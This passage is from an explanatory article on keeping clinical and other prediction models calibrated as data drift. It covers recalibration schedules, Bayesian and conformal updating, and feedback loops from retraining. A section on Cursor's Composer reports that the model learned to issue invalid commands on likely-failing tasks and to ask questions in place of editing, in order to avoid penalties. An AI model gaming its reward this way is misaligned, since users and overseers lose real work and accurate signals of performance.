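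| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.114 | 0.80 |
| Closed testing procedure | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.58 |
| Refit every time | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.114 | 0.57 |

Refitting the model every quarter on only that quarter's data ranked patients worse than never updating it, and the predictions were far too extreme. Each refit estimated 15 numbers from about 60 deaths. In 7 of the 24 quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, so the data contained no information about that predictor's weight. Refitting every quarter on the last two years of data improved the Brier score to 0.113 and the slope to 0.76, about as good as simple recalibration.

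The closed testing procedure did not prevent this problem. Schnellinger and colleagues report that, in 24 quarterly decisions, the procedure left the model unchanged 12 times, recalibrated it 7 times and refitted it 5 times. The refits are probably why the procedure did worse than recalibrating every quarter. With little data, a significance test can miss a real change or select a complicated model that happens to fit one quarter's patients.

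The study's use of outcome data makes frequent updating look better than it would be in practice. The outcome was death within a year, but the study used each quarter's outcomes to update the model for patients treated in the next quarter. A real transplant programme would have to wait another year for those outcomes. Schnellinger and colleagues say that such delays need prospective research.

*Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* (Davis, 2019) introduces a different test that works for any type of model with a yes-or-no outcome. The test accounts for how uncertain each correction is, given the number of recent outcomes, and recommends a simple correction unless a more complex one would be more accurate. In simulations, it usually recommended no update when nothing had changed, an intercept correction when the outcome rate had changed, and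 refitting when the relations between predictors and outcome had changed. On hospital records with few recent outcomes, it sometimes chose a simpler correction than later results justified. That error is safer than choosing too complex a correction, given what refitting did to the lung-transplant model.

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) compared test-based updating with never updating and with refitting every year, for two kinds of logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. The test mostly selected occasional recalibration, and models updated this way were better calibrated than those never updated or refitted every year. The four kinds of model needed different corrections at different times, so one updating plan may not suit every model a hospital runs.

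Another advantage of recalibration is that it needs only predictions and outcomes. Schnellinger and colleagues note that hospitals sharing a model can pool these data without exchanging full patient records.

### Choosing which outcomes to use

Recent outcomes describe current patients best, but restricting an update to them leaves less data. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022), on patients in hospital with COVID-19, used the latest 2,000 patients, based on a calculation of how many its models needed. The software that Davis and colleagues used for the surgical models set the number of cases automatically. Its drift detector identified a window of recent cases that reflected the model's current performance, and the software fitted the correction to those cases.

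Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, tested four update policies using data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted which weeks would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar. They divided each of four datasets into six periods and either left the model unchanged or refitted it on all past data, on the latest period only, or on a random sample of past data about as large as one period.

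Refitting on all past data and refitting on the random sample gave similar AUCs, higher and steadier than those from refitting on only the latest period. Refitting on the latest period also widened the differences in error rates between patient groups. Leaving the model alone was not always the worst policy.

The random sample and the latest period contained about the same number of observations, so the amount of data can't explain the difference, but the number of patients might. Each patient belonged to only one period, which works out at about 16 to 30 patients per period, while the random sample drew on many more. A patient's data tend to be similar from week to week, so the invented hospital shouldn't count ten admissions of the same patient as ten independent outcomes.

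### Testing and releasing the correction

The hospital needs to test the corrected model on patients whose outcomes weren't used to fit it. It can fit the correction to the older two-thirds of recent patients, then compare the corrected and current models on the newest third. If the correction doesn't clearly improve calibration in that third, the hospital should keep the current model.

Improving a model's calibration can worsen another aspect of its performance that matters to users. Davis and colleagues studied 1.7 million operations on US veterans and found that recalibrating the readmission model restored its calibration and accuracy. But its sensitivity, the share of actual readmissions that it flagged, fell below the original level, probably because readmissions had become rarer. The uncorrected model overestimated risk and so flagged more patients, which caught more readmissions but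 also raised more false alarms. Recalibration lowered the scores while the threshold stayed at 8.8%. For the models of death and pneumonia, recalibration stabilised calibration but did not restore accuracy.

About 91% of the operations were on men, and recalibrating the pneumonia model improved calibration more for men than for women. In later years, the difference in calibration between the sexes was larger with the updated model than with the original.

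The invented hospital should therefore count how many decisions recalibration will change. Raising every patient's log-odds by 0.38 increases the number of patients above the nurse's threshold from 150 to 230 per 1,000, which means about 30 more calls a week. If the nurse has no time for them, the hospital must hire help or raise the threshold. Otherwise, she will have to choose whom to leave out. That would also make later outcomes harder to interpret, because nobody could tell from the scores who had received a call.

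Before release, the hospital can run the new version for a few weeks without showing its scores to anyone, to catch programming errors such as a correction applied twice. On the release date, the hospital should tell staff what a given score now means, attach a version number to every score, and keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back. If a regulator must approve changes, each release also takes time and money, which is a reason to avoid frequent small ones.

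### How often to update

Suppose a smaller hospital discharges 500 patients a quarter, about 10% of them return, and the return rate rises by 0.5 percentage points a quarter. A yearly update leaves an error of up to 2 points by the end of the year, even if it was exactly right when it was made. A quarterly update reduces this to 0.5 points, but it relies on only 500 outcomes, so the standard error of a 10% rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or 1.3 points. With a full year's 2,000 outcomes, the standard error is 0.7 points.

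The yearly update is worse than this suggests because its 2,000 outcomes are six months old on average. The new version is therefore already 1 point behind when it starts and 3 points behind when the next one replaces it. The hospital can partly avoid this by updating every quarter with outcomes from more than just the latest quarter.

The table combines both sources of error by taking the square root of the average squared error between one update and the next. The last column is for a rate that changes by only 0.05 points a quarter, about as fast as readmissions fell in the veterans' hospitals.

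| Update | Outcomes used | Points behind, fast change | Standard error | Typical error, fast change | Typical error, slow change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Last year (2,000) | 1 to 3 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Quarterly | Last quarter (500) | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Quarterly | Last two quarters (1,000) | 0.5 to 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Quarterly | Last year (2,000) | 1 to 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

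When the rate changes slowly, a quarterly update based on one quarter's outcomes has almost twice the error of a yearly one, because the hospital would mostly be adjusting its scores to random variation. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023) found the same problem in simulations with a constant event rate, where updated models were less well calibrated than one that was never updated. A quarterly update based on a whole year's outcomes does reasonably well whether the rate changes slowly or quickly, although it takes four times as many reviews as a yearly update.

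The calculation assumes that outcomes arrive immediately. Waiting 30 days for them adds about 0.2 points to the lag in the fast case. Waiting a year, as for deaths after a lung transplant, adds 2 points on every schedule, so updating more often removes only a small part of the error. The larger hypothetical hospital has 5,000 discharges a quarter and a standard error of about 0.5 points, so it can update every quarter even on one quarter's data.

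Nobody knows in advance how fast a rate will change, so there is a good argument for updating a model when the evidence shows a need. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), whose researchers developed an alarm to signal that need, describes updating on a predefined schedule as inefficient and sometimes detrimental. In the veterans' study, monitoring led to far fewer corrections than a yearly schedule would have.

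Scheduled reviews are still useful, because this argument is only against changing the model on fixed dates. An alarm can fail because its data feed has stopped or because an affected group is too small to trigger it, and a scheduled review can catch both problems. The hypothetical hospital could review its model every quarter, change it only if the evidence supports a correction, and hold an extra review whenever the alarm goes off.

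### What long gaps between updates did

EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model, had no second version for 13 years, and by 2011 it predicted more than two and a half times as many deaths as occurred. Surgeons use such models to judge hospitals by comparing actual and predicted deaths. A hospital with average patients and twice the national death rate would still have appeared to do better than EuroSCORE predicted.

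EuroSCORE still ranked patients about as well as before, so a new intercept every year or two would probably have removed most of the error. Jenkins and colleagues explain that the model dated quickly because surgical results were improving fast. There was plenty of outcome data to correct it with, but nobody had the job of updating it regularly. Similarly, the managers of the US model for allocating donor lungs updated it only in 2010 and 2015 after its introduction in 2005, although transplant patients were becoming older and sicker.

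People can update a prediction model regularly. QRISK, which predicts heart attacks and strokes, is refitted by its developers every year to recent British data, according to Jenkins and colleagues in 2021. The yearly refitting may be one reason QRISK2 selected far fewer men for treatment than NICE Framingham. It can't be the only reason, because QRISK's developers used data from British patients from the start, whereas the Framingham data came from the United States.

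Google Flu Trends shows how much harm a long gap between updates can do when conditions change quickly. From 2008 to 2015, Google used the frequency of certain searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. Its estimates came out one to two weeks before the official figures, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) bases on reports from clinics.

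Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Google's engineers then built a new version using data from the start of the pandemic and released it in September 2009 (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*). They did not revise it again until August 2013. In the winter of 2012–13, the model greatly overestimated the amount of flu and put the peak three weeks too late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (2014). Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013, and the official figures that showed this came out every week.

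Changes to Google's search engine may have been part of the cause. In 2011 the search engine began to suggest additional search terms, and by early 2012 it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could lead people without flu to search for it. The flu model's managers could have learned about these changes from colleagues.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, tested how accurate Google's estimates would have been with weekly correction. For each week, they fitted a new model to all earlier weeks. It predicted the current week's official figure from the three latest official figures and the four latest Google estimates. They used the official figures available at the time, before later revisions, so the test used no future information. The table gives the average squared error over the whole country and ten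 regions, with a forecast from official figures alone for comparison.

| Flu season | Google's estimate | Corrected every week | Official figures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 2011–12 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 2012–13 | 5.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 2013–14 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 2014–15 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

Weekly correction reduced the error by 89% in the worst season, 2012–13, and by 44% over the other four. Measured as a share of doctor visits, the typical error in 2012–13 fell from about 2.4 percentage points to 0.8. Even so, a forecast from official figures alone would have been more accurate that winter, though it was less accurate than the corrected estimates in the other four seasons. Google's last manual revision, in August 2014, did not markedly improve on earlier versions.

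This correction was reflexive in Swaminathan and colleagues' sense, because it ignored why the searches had changed, yet it still removed most of the error. This was possible because new official figures arrived every week. If a correction was wrong, or its cause had passed, the next few weeks' figures would begin to undo it. A mistaken correction made in a yearly update can stay in use for a year, so people who update yearly have more reason to find the cause first.

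## Letting the model recalibrate itself from outcomes

Kandula and Shaman wrote a program that corrected Google's flu estimates each week without further judgement from them. Google could have run such a program whenever the CDC published new figures, instead of leaving its model unchanged for almost four years.

Software reacts sooner than people because it needs no meeting or approval. Jenkins and colleagues call the time between a change in the data and the response to it "data-action latency". At the invented hospital, each month of delay led to about 10 avoidable readmissions.

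Software can also maintain far more models than staff can. If a hospital reviews 200 models every quarter, its staff must complete more than three reviews every working day, while a program can check all 200 overnight. The program keeps running after the person who wrote it has left, so updates are less likely to lapse as they did for EuroSCORE.

Frequent small updates also avoid sudden jumps in predicted risk. Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* that a patient's QRISK score can change abruptly on the day of the yearly update, even though the patient's real risk does not.

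These advantages depend on a supply of true outcomes, which all the designs below use. (Some software adapts to new inputs alone, without any outcomes to show whether the change helped.)

### Recalibration triggered by a threshold

The simplest design automates what a careful analyst would do. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, by Levy, Coppa and colleagues, tests it on NOCOS, a model that predicts whether a patient admitted with COVID-19 will be alive 28 days later. The data cover 34,912 patients at 12 hospitals of Northwell Health, in the New York area, from March 2020 to April 2022. In the first seven weeks, 23% of patients died within 28 days, compared with 11% of the 25,677 later patients. A model fitted to the first weeks therefore predicted far too many deaths among the later patients.

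The software works as follows:

1. It compares the current model's predictions with the outcomes of 2,000 consecutive patients.
2. It calculates the integrated calibration index, which is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and a smooth curve of observed frequencies.
3. If the gap exceeds 0.03, or 3 percentage points, it estimates a new intercept and slope from the same 2,000 patients.
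4. It applies the correction only to patients admitted after the 28-day follow-up has ended, because the outcomes would not have been known earlier.
5. It moves the window forward by 500 patients and starts again.

The table gives results over all the later patients for NOCOS and for a more flexible model made of boosted decision trees.

| Update when the gap exceeds 0.03 | NOCOS, calibration error | NOCOS, AUC | Trees, calibration error | Trees, AUC |
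|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.758 | 0.109 | 0.762 |
| Intercept | 0.021 | 0.753 | 0.015 | 0.759 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.755 | 0.016 | 0.759 |
| Re-estimate all weights | 0.014 | 0.749 | 0.015 | 0.749 |
| Choose predictors again and re-estimate | 0.019 | 0.758 | 0.017 | 0.736 |

Recalibrating the intercept and slope reduced NOCOS's error from 0.119 to 0.016, and recalibrating the intercept alone achieved most of this reduction. The AUC fell slightly. Recalibration can't reorder patients scored by the same version of the model, so the fall must come from comparing patients scored by different versions.

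Levy and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which is based on the number of deaths a model correctly predicts, minus a penalty for false alarms. Without updates, the models had a negative net benefit over a wide range of decision thresholds, so using them would have led to worse decisions than ignoring them. With updates, it was mostly positive.

The researchers simulated the updates by replaying later patients' records rather than running them live, although the paper calls these patients a prospective cohort. The simulation included the 28-day wait, and the results became too optimistic when the researchers removed it.

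They chose the threshold of 0.03 by trying different values on the records up to 15 November 2021. Their reported results cover 23 months, about 19 of which fall in that tuning period, so the settings had an advantage that a live system would lack. However, all 6,428 patients from the omicron wave came after the tuning period, and calibration differed little between them and earlier patients. It also differed little by sex and by race. A more serious limitation is that the overall error pools two years of predictions. If the predicted risks were too high in one wave and too low in the next, the errors could partly cancel.

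Predictions could also have influenced care. Northwell's triage teams used the NOCOS calculator to help decide patients' level of care and when to discharge them, and palliative-care teams used it in discussions about treatment. If a low predicted chance of survival led to less intensive treatment, the patient's death would have made the prediction look right. The study was a replay, so it also can't show what would have happened if doctors had acted on the updated scores.

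A fixed threshold can leave part of an error in place. Suppose the invented hospital uses the same settings and all its scores suddenly become 5 percentage points too low. After 1,000 new patients, half the window still predates the change, so the average gap is 2.5 points. After 1,500, the gap is 3.75 points, which triggers a correction of about that size. The remaining 1.25 points are below the threshold and may stay uncorrected indefinitely. At 385 discharges a week, collecting the 1,500 patients takes four weeks, and the last of their outcomes arrive 30 days later.

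The hospital would still need staff to look after the program. Levy and colleagues note that the program's data pipelines and retraining scripts need maintenance, and they recommend that a clinician or a developer, preferably both, review the updates periodically.

### Bayesian updating with a forgetting factor

Bayesian updating changes the model a little with every batch of outcomes, without waiting for the error to reach a threshold. For each coefficient, the software stores an estimate and a variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. When a new batch arrives, the software divides the old variance by a forgetting factor λ, a number slightly below 1, which makes the old estimate less certain. It then combines the old estimate with the evidence from the new batch, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. The result is the starting estimate for the next batch.

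Suppose the invented hospital's current intercept correction is 0, with a variance of 0.0025. The estimate from the latest month's patients alone is 0.38, with a variance of 0.006. If λ is 0.99, the old variance rises only to 0.002525, so the old estimate gets 70% of the weight and the updated correction is 0.11. This raises a score of 10% to 11%, whereas the latest month's estimate alone would raise it to 14%. If λ is 0.5, the updated correction is 0.17.

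The forgetting factor therefore determines how quickly the model can follow a change. If software updates a rate this way, the outcomes behind the estimate are on average λ/(1 − λ) updates old. The table applies this to weekly updates at the invented hospital, with 385 patients a week and a return rate of about 12%. As in the earlier comparison of update schedules, a fast change is 0.5 percentage points a quarter and a slow one is 0.05. All figures are in percentage points.

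| Forgetting factor | Behind a fast change | Behind a slow change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| 0.97 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The right factor depends on how fast the rate will change and how often the software updates the model. With a factor of 0.99, the outcomes have an average age of nearly two years if updates are weekly, but less than two days if the model is updated after every patient. In their 2018 review, Jenkins and colleagues found one study that used 0.99 and described a proposal to choose a new factor at each update, which needs much more computation. Sudden changes remain difficult because a factor that suits a stable year makes the model adapt too slowly in a pandemic.

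Levy and colleagues included a Bayesian version of their logistic regression, which updated at every step of the window. Its calibration error was 0.024, compared with 0.116 for the locked version and 0.015 for recalibration triggered by the threshold. The Bayesian version did far better than no updating, but on these data the simpler threshold-triggered recalibration did slightly better.

An extension called dynamic model averaging runs several models at once and gives more weight to those that have recently predicted well. This lets a new predictor gain influence gradually. In one comparison in the 2018 review, averaging helped most early on, and the models differed less after about 200 updates.

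Software can also take over gradually from people. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a study protocol, describes a heart-risk model that is meant to receive a Bayesian update after every patient. Patient representatives wanted human oversight at first, so the researchers planned to update the model only once a quarter during the first year, to imitate a schedule of human review meetings.

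### Online recalibration with a guarantee

The calculations above are reliable only if risks change roughly as the Bayesian model assumes. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) proves guarantees that hold even if those assumptions are wrong and the data change in the most damaging way possible.

Their guarantees concern the average loss, where the loss for each patient is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If a patient with a score of 10% comes back, the loss is −ln(0.1), or 2.30. If the patient stays at home, it is −ln(0.9), or 0.11. The paper defines two kinds of regret:

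- Type I regret is the amount by which updating increases the average loss, compared with locking the original model. Updating too eagerly increases it.
- Type II regret is the amount by which the average loss exceeds that of the best sequence of corrections, chosen with hindsight. Updating too slowly increases it.

The first method, BLR, starts from the original model's correction and revises it using Bayes' theorem after each outcome. It assumes that one correction is right for the whole period. The second, MarBLR, allows the right correction to change, and the developer sets the probability and typical size of those changes in advance. BLR's upper limit on Type I regret shrinks towards zero as outcomes accumulate, but MarBLR's does not, because a method that always allows for change will sometimes respond to noise.

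Before deployment, the developer can set a limit on Type I regret by choosing how strongly the method initially favours the original model. In most of their tests, Feng and colleagues set the limit at 5% of the locked model's initial loss. If that loss averages 0.36 per patient, updating can add at most 0.018 to the average. This limit is useful to a hospital worried that self-updating will do harm. The method must be able to return to the original model, so when it combines that model with a retrained one, it must keep the original's scores as an input.

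A limit on average loss does not protect every patient at every moment. Feng and colleagues simulated a tree model that suddenly began retraining on only its latest 30 cases. The combined predictions of this model and the original got worse, then recovered as the method gave the retrained model less weight. Patients scored in the meantime would have received the worse predictions.

The guarantee also does not cover subgroups. In another simulation, group A made up 20% of patients and group B 80%, and their risks changed at different times. The table gives MarBLR's average calibration error on an index where 0 is ideal.

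| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Locked model | 1.371 | 0.612 |
| One correction for everyone | 0.590 | 0.176 |
| Correction that depends on the group | 0.498 | 0.233 |

Updating helped both groups, but with a single correction, group A's error was more than three times group B's. Letting the correction depend on the group narrowed the difference, partly by making group B's predictions worse. A hospital has to run a separate updater for each group to guarantee the result for each, and a small group's updater then learns from few outcomes. The limits on regret also grow in proportion to the number of variables in the correction, so they can become too loose to be useful for complex updates.

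Feng and colleagues also replayed 108,002 hospital admissions in San Francisco from 2012 to 2020, using a model that predicts a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The locked model's calibration error was 1.526. BLR reduced it to 0.693 and MarBLR to 0.450. Recalibration hardly changed the AUC of 0.904, but combining the original model with one refitted automatically every 270 admissions raised it to about 0.925. The refitted model alone had almost the same AUC as the combination but was less well calibrated.

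The guarantees assume that the hospital can measure true outcomes without bias. If the nurse's calls prevent returns, the method can meet its guarantee for recorded returns and still underestimate the risk of patients who get no call.

### Prediction intervals that adjust themselves

Developers of models that predict a number often want a range that contains the true value a stated share of the time. Suppose the invented hospital forecasts each evening how many emergency patients it will admit the next day, and wants a range that is right on 90% of days. Conformal prediction builds this range from past errors. It finds the error size that 90% of past forecasts did not exceed. If that size is 12 patients and tomorrow's forecast is 60, the range is 48 to 72. The method works if tomorrow's error is exchangeable with the earlier ones. Drift violates this condition.

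Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, adjusts the range after every outcome. It replaces the fixed miss rate of 10% with a working rate a, which it updates by the rule

a_new = a_old + γ × (0.1 − miss)

where miss is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 if not. The step size γ was 0.005 in their experiments. Each correct range therefore raises a by 0.0005, which makes the next range slightly narrower, and each miss lowers a by 0.0045, which makes it wider. One miss cancels nine correct ranges, so a stays level only if the ranges miss 10% of the time.

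The guarantee follows almost directly from this rule. If a falls below 0, the range becomes infinitely wide and can't miss, so a rises again. If a rises above 1, the range is empty and must miss, so a falls. This keeps a within or close to the interval from 0 to 1, so its upward and downward steps must nearly cancel, whatever the data are. With these settings, the average miss rate after T forecasts differs from 10% by at most 181/T. This limit is about 5 percentage points after ten years of daily forecasts and less than 2 points after 10,000 forecasts. A larger step size tightens the limit but makes the ranges fluctuate more.

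Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks and found that it performed well on all of them. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, the adaptive ranges stayed near 90% coverage during the 2008 financial crisis, while ranges that did not adapt failed. They also predicted vote totals in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night in 2020. Adaptation kept coverage close to 90%, whereas coverage without it fell sharply when results began to come from a new time zone. When Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing each stock's error by its predicted volatility, coverage swung much more widely, so the way developers measure errors still matters.

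*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the ordinary conformal one, because it applies only to average coverage over the stream of data. Software could meet a 90% target with useless ranges, infinitely wide on nine days and empty on the tenth. Coverage could also average 90% while being 80% for a fifth of patients and 92.5% for the rest. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes a method that reached its target coverage in each of 20 simulated groups. Ordinary conformal prediction gave every group ranges of the same width, so its ranges missed too often in the group with the noisiest outcomes.

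Enforcing the long-run average can make individual ranges less reliable even when nothing is drifting. A perfect forecaster with a 10% miss rate would miss about 1,000 times in 10,000 forecasts, give or take about 30 by chance. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that a guarantee loose enough to allow this chance variation can be met without making predictions substantially worse in stable conditions. A guarantee that becomes tighter than this over time does make them worse, because the software must respond to a chance run of misses as if conditions had changed. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step size keeps making these adjustments however long conditions stay the same.

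A limit that applies at every moment requires even wider ranges. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, studies a rule under which misses may never exceed 10% of the forecasts made so far. The first nine ranges must include every possible outcome, since a single miss among them would break the rule. Even software given the exact distribution of outcomes would have to produce wider ranges than it would without the rule.

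Late outcomes also weaken the guarantee. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that a delay of 30 steps in effect splits the updates into 30 sequences, each of which learns from one outcome in 30. By the same reasoning as before, the limit of 181/T becomes 30 times as large. They also suggest comparing the delay with how long past errors remain informative. A 30-day delay matters little if a change lasts a year, but a correction for a ten-day surge in admissions would arrive after the surge ended. In their simulations, this comparison predicted performance well for one kind of drift and less well for two others.

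*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that delays can also cause overshooting, because the software makes several predictions before it can measure the effect of an update. Suppose the invented hospital corrects its readmission scores every day. For 30 days after the first correction, the new outcomes come from patients with uncorrected scores and still show the old error, so software that ignored the delay would correct the same error again each day. To prevent this, the software can recalculate those patients' scores with the current version before comparing them with the outcomes.

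### Products that retrain on their users' reactions

The medical examples are replays or plans, but some commercial products update this often in live use. One is Tab, a model from the code editor company Cursor. It predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept or reject the suggestion. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. They write that most other developers of language models release new versions every few months.

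The training method, reinforcement learning, gives each action a numerical reward and makes actions with high rewards more likely. In a simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25, so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. To do this, it must estimate the chance of acceptance, much as a calibrated risk score estimates the chance of an outcome. Each update is calculated in a way that is valid only if the data come from the version being updated, which is why Cursor releases new versions so often.

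The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to reject. A programmer who accepts a suggestion wanted the code at that moment, but the code could still contain an error.

Cursor later applied this approach to Composer, a language model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Software collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if the results show no significant decline. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person approves each release, so it is unclear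 whether this is self-updating in the strict sense.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users at the same time. The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, but they are stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison would give, because changes in users' work affect both versions.

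Training also twice taught Composer to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Composer sometimes has to issue commands, such as one to read a file. Cursor at first left invalid commands out of the training data, so a failed task that included one brought no penalty. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. This is a form of the missing-outcome problem lenders have with rejected applicants, except that the model's own behaviour determined which outcomes were missing. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

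In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits began to fall steeply, and Cursor's staff noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such behaviour is harder to hide from real users than from simulated tests, since users want to get their work done. But the reward that encouraged the questions was built from users' reactions, and staff noticed the problem because they were also tracking how often the model edited code.

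## Retraining on outcomes that the model has changed

A model that learns from outcomes can also get worse because people act on its predictions successfully. Suppose a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, and a model correctly predicts a high risk for patients who take it. Doctors respond by stopping the drug, so fewer of these patients are admitted. The training records still list the drug, because the software reads prescriptions before doctors change them. A model retrained on these records learns that patients on the drug do fairly well. If it replaces the old model, doctors lose their reason to stop the drug, and admissions rise again.

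Liley and colleagues give this example in their 2021 paper. They use the term "naive updating" for fitting a new score to recent outcomes and replacing the old score with it, without allowing for what people did because of the old one. Naive updating does no harm if nobody acts on the score. It can even suit the manager planning next month's beds, who needs to know how many patients will return despite the nurse's calls. It does harm when people use the new score to decide whom to treat.

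### Scores that settle at the wrong level

Suppose half of a certain group of patients would have the event without treatment. Staff treat patients more intensively the higher their score, and each point of score lowers the actual risk by 0.6 points. If staff see a score of z, the share of patients who have the event is

h(z) = 0.5 − 0.6z

The next version learns this share and gives it to similar patients as their score.

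| Version | Score | Patients who have the event while staff use this version |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 20% |
| Second | 20% | 38% |
| Third | 38% | 27% |
| Fourth | 27% | 34% |
| Eventually | 31% | 31% |

The untreated risk stays at 50% throughout. The first version's score matches this risk, so staff treat these patients intensively and only 20% have the event. The second version gives them a score of 20%, so staff treat them less intensively and 38% have the event. Each new score is on the opposite side of 31% from the previous one and 60% as far away. The scores therefore approach 31%, the fixed point, which is the only score that retraining leaves unchanged.

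At the fixed point, the model is perfectly calibrated because it predicts the risk that remains after staff act on its prediction. But 31% of patients have the event, compared with 20% under the first version. Anyone checking calibration would have rejected the first version because it predicted 50% and the hospital observed 20%.

Part of the difference arises because staff treat less at a score of 31% than at 50%, which saves money. But the scores that retraining settles at can also lead staff to allocate treatment poorly, even when those scores are accurate. Liley and colleagues give an example with two equally common kinds of patient, one at high risk and one at low risk. Retraining settles at scores of about 63% and 23%, and 42.8% of all patients have the event. Giving all the treatment to the high-risk patients would cost the same and reduce this slightly, to 42.3%.

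### Scores that swing between two values

Now suppose staff treat everyone who scores above 30%, and treatment lowers the risk from 50% to 10%. The first version gives a score of 50%, so staff treat these patients and 10% have the event. The second version, trained on those outcomes, gives 10%, so staff treat nobody and 50% have the event. The third version gives 50% again, and the scores keep alternating. On average 30% of patients have the event, compared with 10% if the hospital had never updated the model.

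Both patterns would occur at the invented hospital, where the nurse calls everyone who scores 20% or higher and her calls prevent a third of returns. If a patient's untreated risk is 45%, a call lowers it to 30%. The retrained score of 30% is still above the threshold, so the calls continue and the score stays at 30%. If a patient's untreated risk is 24%, a call lowers it to 16%, so the retrained model drops the patient from the nurse's list. Without calls, the risk returns to 24%, so the next version restores the patient to the list, and the one after that drops the patient again.

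The same happens to every patient whose untreated risk is at least 20% but below 30%. Suppose these patients make up 90 of every 1,000 and have an average risk of 24%. If the hospital retrained the model every year and discharged 20,000 patients a year, it would have about 140 avoidable returns every second year.

Liley and colleagues prove when scores settle and when they swing. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

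- A higher score leads to more intervention, and intervention lowers risk.
- Both effects are smooth, so a tiny change in the score never causes a sudden jump.
- Each version fits the outcomes perfectly and uses only the latest period's data.
- Each period brings new patients of the same kind, and the model uses their characteristics from before treatment.
- Nothing else changes, including how staff respond to a given score.

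Under these assumptions h is a decreasing function with exactly one fixed point. If its slope there is −1 or steeper, the scores end up swinging between two values unless they start at the fixed point. The scores settle if they affect interventions weakly enough, and interventions affect risk weakly enough, to keep the slope between −1 and 0 over the range the scores cover. In the first example the slope is −0.6.

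The threshold example violates the smoothness assumption because the risk jumps from 50% to 10% when the score passes 30%. It is a simplified limit of increasingly steep smooth responses, and it has no fixed point. Smooth responses can also cause swings. In another of the paper's examples, where h(z) = 1/(1 + (1 + z)⁸), the scores start at 50%, fall to 4%, rise to 43%, and eventually alternate between about 9% and 33%.

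In real hospitals, staff respond differently to the same score, risks drift, and models fit imperfectly, so the numbers are unlikely to be this regular. But the retrained model estimates untreated risk incorrectly even under the assumptions of perfect fit and unchanging risks, which favour it.

### A better method that looks worse

A hospital may also replace its model because it has found a better statistical method. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which the better method produces a less accurate score. The old model gives a score of 73% to patients whose two measurements add up to more than zero, and 20% to everyone else. Its scores differ from the true risks by 12.4 percentage points on average. The new model is a logistic regression, which has exactly the right form for these patients. Its average error would be only 5.6 points if it were fitted to outcomes that nobody had influenced.

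But the hospital fits the logistic regression to outcomes from a period when staff used the crude score. They moved resources from low-scoring patients to high-scoring ones, which lowered the risk for high scorers and raised it for low scorers. The risk now rises with the sum of the two measurements, drops abruptly where the sum is zero, and then rises again. A logistic regression can't reproduce that drop. Its average error is 19.7 points against this altered risk and 21.5 points against the untreated risk, which the hospital could estimate from a holdout group.

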